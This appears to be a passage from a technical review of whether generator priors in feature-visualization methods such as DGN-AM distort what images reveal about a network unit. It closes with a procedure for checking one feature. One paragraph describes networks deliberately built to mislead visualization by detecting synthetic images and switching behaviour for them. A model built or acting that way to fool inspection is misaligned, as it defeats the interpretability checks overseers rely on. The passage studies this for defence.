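g = 0.5h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃

Raising h₁ adds both mower and grass, so this generator tends to put grass under mowers. The search can also add grass through h₂ or remove it through h₃. Start from h = (1, 1, 1), which gives one unit of each, and follow the gradient until no entry can move any further, ignoring the penalty on the code:

| Target unit | Activation | Final code | Mower | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
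| Grass raises its activation | m + g | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 4.5 |
| Grass makes no difference | m | (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Grass lowers its activation | m − g | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The grass doubles even for the unit that ignores it, and the generator causes all of that increase. Comparing only the top and bottom rows correctly shows that the generator can draw mowers with or without grass and that the unit influences the result, but it doesn't reveal this effect of the generator.

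One could easily test whether an image's colour comes from the generator G by converting G's images to grayscale before they enter the target network and running the search as usual. The activation then cannot depend on colour, so if the search for the "strawberry" unit still produces red strawberries, the red comes from G. The same test works for any feature that one can remove from the target network's input.

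### Copied photographs

G learned to reconstruct ImageNet's training photographs, so a search might find the code of one of them and reproduce it. To check, Nguyen and colleagues took sample images and looked up the nearest training photograph of the same class for each. They measured distance in pixels and in the features of each of CaffeNet's eight layers. A slightly shifted copy can be far from the original in pixels but close in features. They found no evidence of memorization.

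They consider searching within one class a harder test than searching the whole dataset. For detecting copies, the whole dataset is the harder test, because the nearest photograph in it can never be farther away than the nearest one in a single class. The choice probably made little difference, since a copied image of a lipstick would most likely come from the lipstick class.

The comparison was again by eye and covered only copies of whole photographs, so G could still have copied parts of them. It is also weak evidence about how much G contributes in general, because a generator can add grass under every mower without copying any particular lawn.

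### Networks trained on less data

Images synthesized for the networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet were worse than those for the network trained on the full dataset, which is some indirect evidence that the target network affects image quality. If G alone determined quality, the images would have looked equally good.

The images were still recognizable, which Nguyen and colleagues take as evidence that G is not too specialized to a well-trained network. But G could also be making poorly trained networks look better than they are. The accuracy figures do not show which explanation is right, because even the weakest network, at 20.2%, did about 200 times better than chance (0.1% for 1,000 classes) and may have learned what many of the objects look like. Repeating the comparison with a pixel search, without G, would help. If the three networks' images then differed much more, G was probably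 hiding some of the difference.

### How G could hide a unit's preferences

In most of the DGN-AM experiments, CaffeNet was the encoder, the source of the feature loss and the target network. Its class units are only two layers above fc6, whose features form the code h. If CaffeNet encodes G(h) as something close to h, the search amounts to finding fc6 features that activate the class unit and using G to turn them into an image. This may explain why the images are so clear, but it could also make CaffeNet's features look more natural than they are. The main PPGN experiments also use one network, AlexNet, as both encoder and target.

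The altered-image networks give some reassurance here. They had CaffeNet's architecture but their own weights, and their images still reflected what they had learned.

Another concern is G's tolerance for noise in the code. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* suggests that when the search reaches an unrealistic code, G can turn it into a realistic image. This is useful for generating pictures but a problem for studying a unit. The search may have reached an odd code because the unit responds to something odd, which G then leaves out of the image.

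The poor DGN-AM images for face units show that an image can also misrepresent what a unit really prefers. The generator may be partly responsible for the lower image quality with other architectures too.

### Some changes are easier for G than others

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, studied how generated images respond to small changes in the code. They tested several generators, including Dosovitskiy and Brox's fc6 generator, which DGN-AM uses. They measured the difference between images with LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on deep features. For a small change δ in the code, the squared distance between the old and new images is approximately

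d² ≈ δᵀHδ

where H is a matrix that they computed from the generator. The eigenvectors of H are directions in the space of codes, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the image changes along its direction.

In every generator they tested, a small fraction of the directions accounted for most of the visible change. The eigenvalues typically spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. Many directions had almost no visible effect, and more than half of the human viewers in a test saw no change when the code moved along them. The strong and weak directions were also similar throughout the space of codes, especially in generators with a conventional design like G's.

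This kind of imbalance affects a gradient search, as a short calculation shows. (It is not from Wang and Ponce.) Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code, and let g be the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. One step changes the code by εJᵀg, so the image changes by approximately

Δx ≈ εJJᵀg

A pixel search would change the image by εg. In a code search, the extra factor JJᵀ multiplies the part of that change along each of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue. Suppose changes along two eigenvectors raise the activation equally per unit of pixel change, but their eigenvalues are 100 and 1. A pixel search makes both changes the same size, whereas a code search makes the first 100 times as large as the second.

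G can therefore influence which changes appear first, as well as which images are possible. DGN-AM takes only a small number of steps, so a change that G makes slowly may never become visible. Running the search for longer and comparing the images would show whether such changes appear later. Wang and Ponce's eigenvalues are based on perceptual distance instead of pixel distance, so they don't directly give the size of this effect. Their measurements also describe the generator alone, without a target unit, so they don't show how much of a preferred image G supplied.

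### Reliability tests on other methods

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested images made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, which uses no generator. They ran the images for class units through Inception-V1 and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. The scores rose in the last third.

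DGN-AM images would probably score higher, because G learned to produce images whose pool5 features match those of photographs. A high score would partly reflect G's training, so the check cannot measure how much of an image came from G, though it can detect images that a network processes unnaturally. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that passing the check does not guarantee that a method is trustworthy.

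Researchers have also built networks designed to mislead visualization. In one, a small added classifier detected synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy and switched the unit to a different behaviour for them. The unit's visualization could then show anything, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another design added components that stay inactive for photographs and respond only to the higher activations that synthetic images reach.

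Neither experiment used G, but the second trick might work against it, since Xiao and Kreiman's images from the same generator also produced higher activations than real photographs. G's images might be harder for the classifier to detect because they look more like photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing which images activate it most and least, and how strongly, cannot guarantee a correct prediction for any other image. It cannot even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the other image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. DGN-AM has the same limit, since it searches only the images G can produce and may miss the true maximum. The proof concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that preferred images are usually misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using preferred images to explore hypotheses, not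 to confirm them, and combining them with other evidence such as photographs.

Görgün and colleagues tried to improve the images themselves with VITAL, which adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, rather than maximizing an activation. They compared it with three other methods, but not with DGN-AM or PPGN. VITAL does not use a generator, but the reference photographs can introduce the same unwanted content, since most photographs of lawn mowers include grass. For hidden units, VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to identify features relevant to the target unit and gives them more weight. Applying relevance propagation to a DGN-AM image could help show which parts of the picture raise the activation.

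### Treating the prior as part of the answer

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the prior an explicit part of the explanation. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images and s(x) is the activation of a feature, they sample images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where β sets how strongly the activation counts. At β = 0 the samples come from the prior alone, and as β rises they shift towards images with high activations. For a given average activation, this distribution is the one that departs least from natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested the approach with a diffusion model on features of DINOv3, a more recent vision model, and did not test G.

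Their formula gives a useful baseline at β = 0, and comparing those samples with samples at a higher β shows what the feature changed. But this comparison does not separate causes from correlates. Suppose 1% of natural images show a lawn mower, and grass appears in 80% of those images and 20% of all others. Let s be 1 for images with a mower and 0 otherwise, so grass has no effect on it. When exp(β) = 10,000, the share of samples with grass rises from about 21% at β = 0 to 79%. This correctly describes the natural images that activate the feature, but someone who read the samples as a list of causes would wrongly include grass.

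Researchers still use learned priors to make preferred images. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) combines a variational autoencoder with a diffusion model to generate these images for brain regions and network units, and reports more realistic results than a recent competing method. Greater realism does not answer the objection that details in the image may come from the generator, because a better model of photographs can also add more convincing details that don't affect the unit's response.

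### A procedure for checking one feature

To check whether a feature in an image comes from the unit, it helps to start with a specific claim, such as "grass raises the activation of the lawn mower unit". One should fix the search settings before looking at the results and have people count the images with grass without knowing which unit produced them. This limits the influence of choosing by appearance. The following checks are roughly in order of cost:

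1. Real images. Paint out the grass in photographs of mowers and measure the change in activation. Then paint out a similar area of something else, because the editing itself may lower the activation. Adding grass to photographs of mowers on concrete tests the claim in the other direction.
2. An unrelated unit. Run the same search, with the same starting codes, for a unit such as "piano", whose object rarely appears on grass. In addition, give G the code of a photograph of a mower on concrete and see whether the reconstruction contains grass.
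3. A weaker prior. Search over pixels with jitter and total variation, which favour robust or smooth patterns but contain no information about lawns.
4. A second generator. Use one that learned from different photographs, ideally with few mowers on grass. Two generators trained on ImageNet may both have learned to put lawns under mowers.
5. An altered-data network. Cut the mowers out of the training photographs, paste them onto random backgrounds and train a new target network on the results. Grass then no longer helps the network recognize a mower. Run the search on this network with the original G.

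The results have different meanings:

| Check | Result that points to the unit | Result that points to G | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | Removing grass lowers the activation more than the other edit does | Removing grass makes no difference | Unnatural edits may affect the activation |
| Unrelated unit | No grass appears for the piano or in the reconstruction | Grass appears in either | G may add grass only during a search for mowers |
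| Weaker prior | Grass-like texture still appears | None, because a weak search may fail to draw grass | Whether a vague green texture is grass |
| Second generator | Grass appears even though this generator rarely saw it with mowers | Grass disappears and the activation is just as high | The new generator may be bad at drawing grass |
| Altered-data network | Grass disappears | Grass remains | The new network may differ in other ways |

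The test with real images should count most when the results conflict, because it uses neither a generator nor a search. It also takes less compute than most of the other tests. The altered-data network requires training a classifier from scratch, so it makes sense only if the other tests leave an important question open.

The same edit is worth making to the synthetic image. Suppose the image produces an activation of 60, and painting out the grass lowers it to 57. The grass then accounts for 5% of the activation, even if it fills half the picture.
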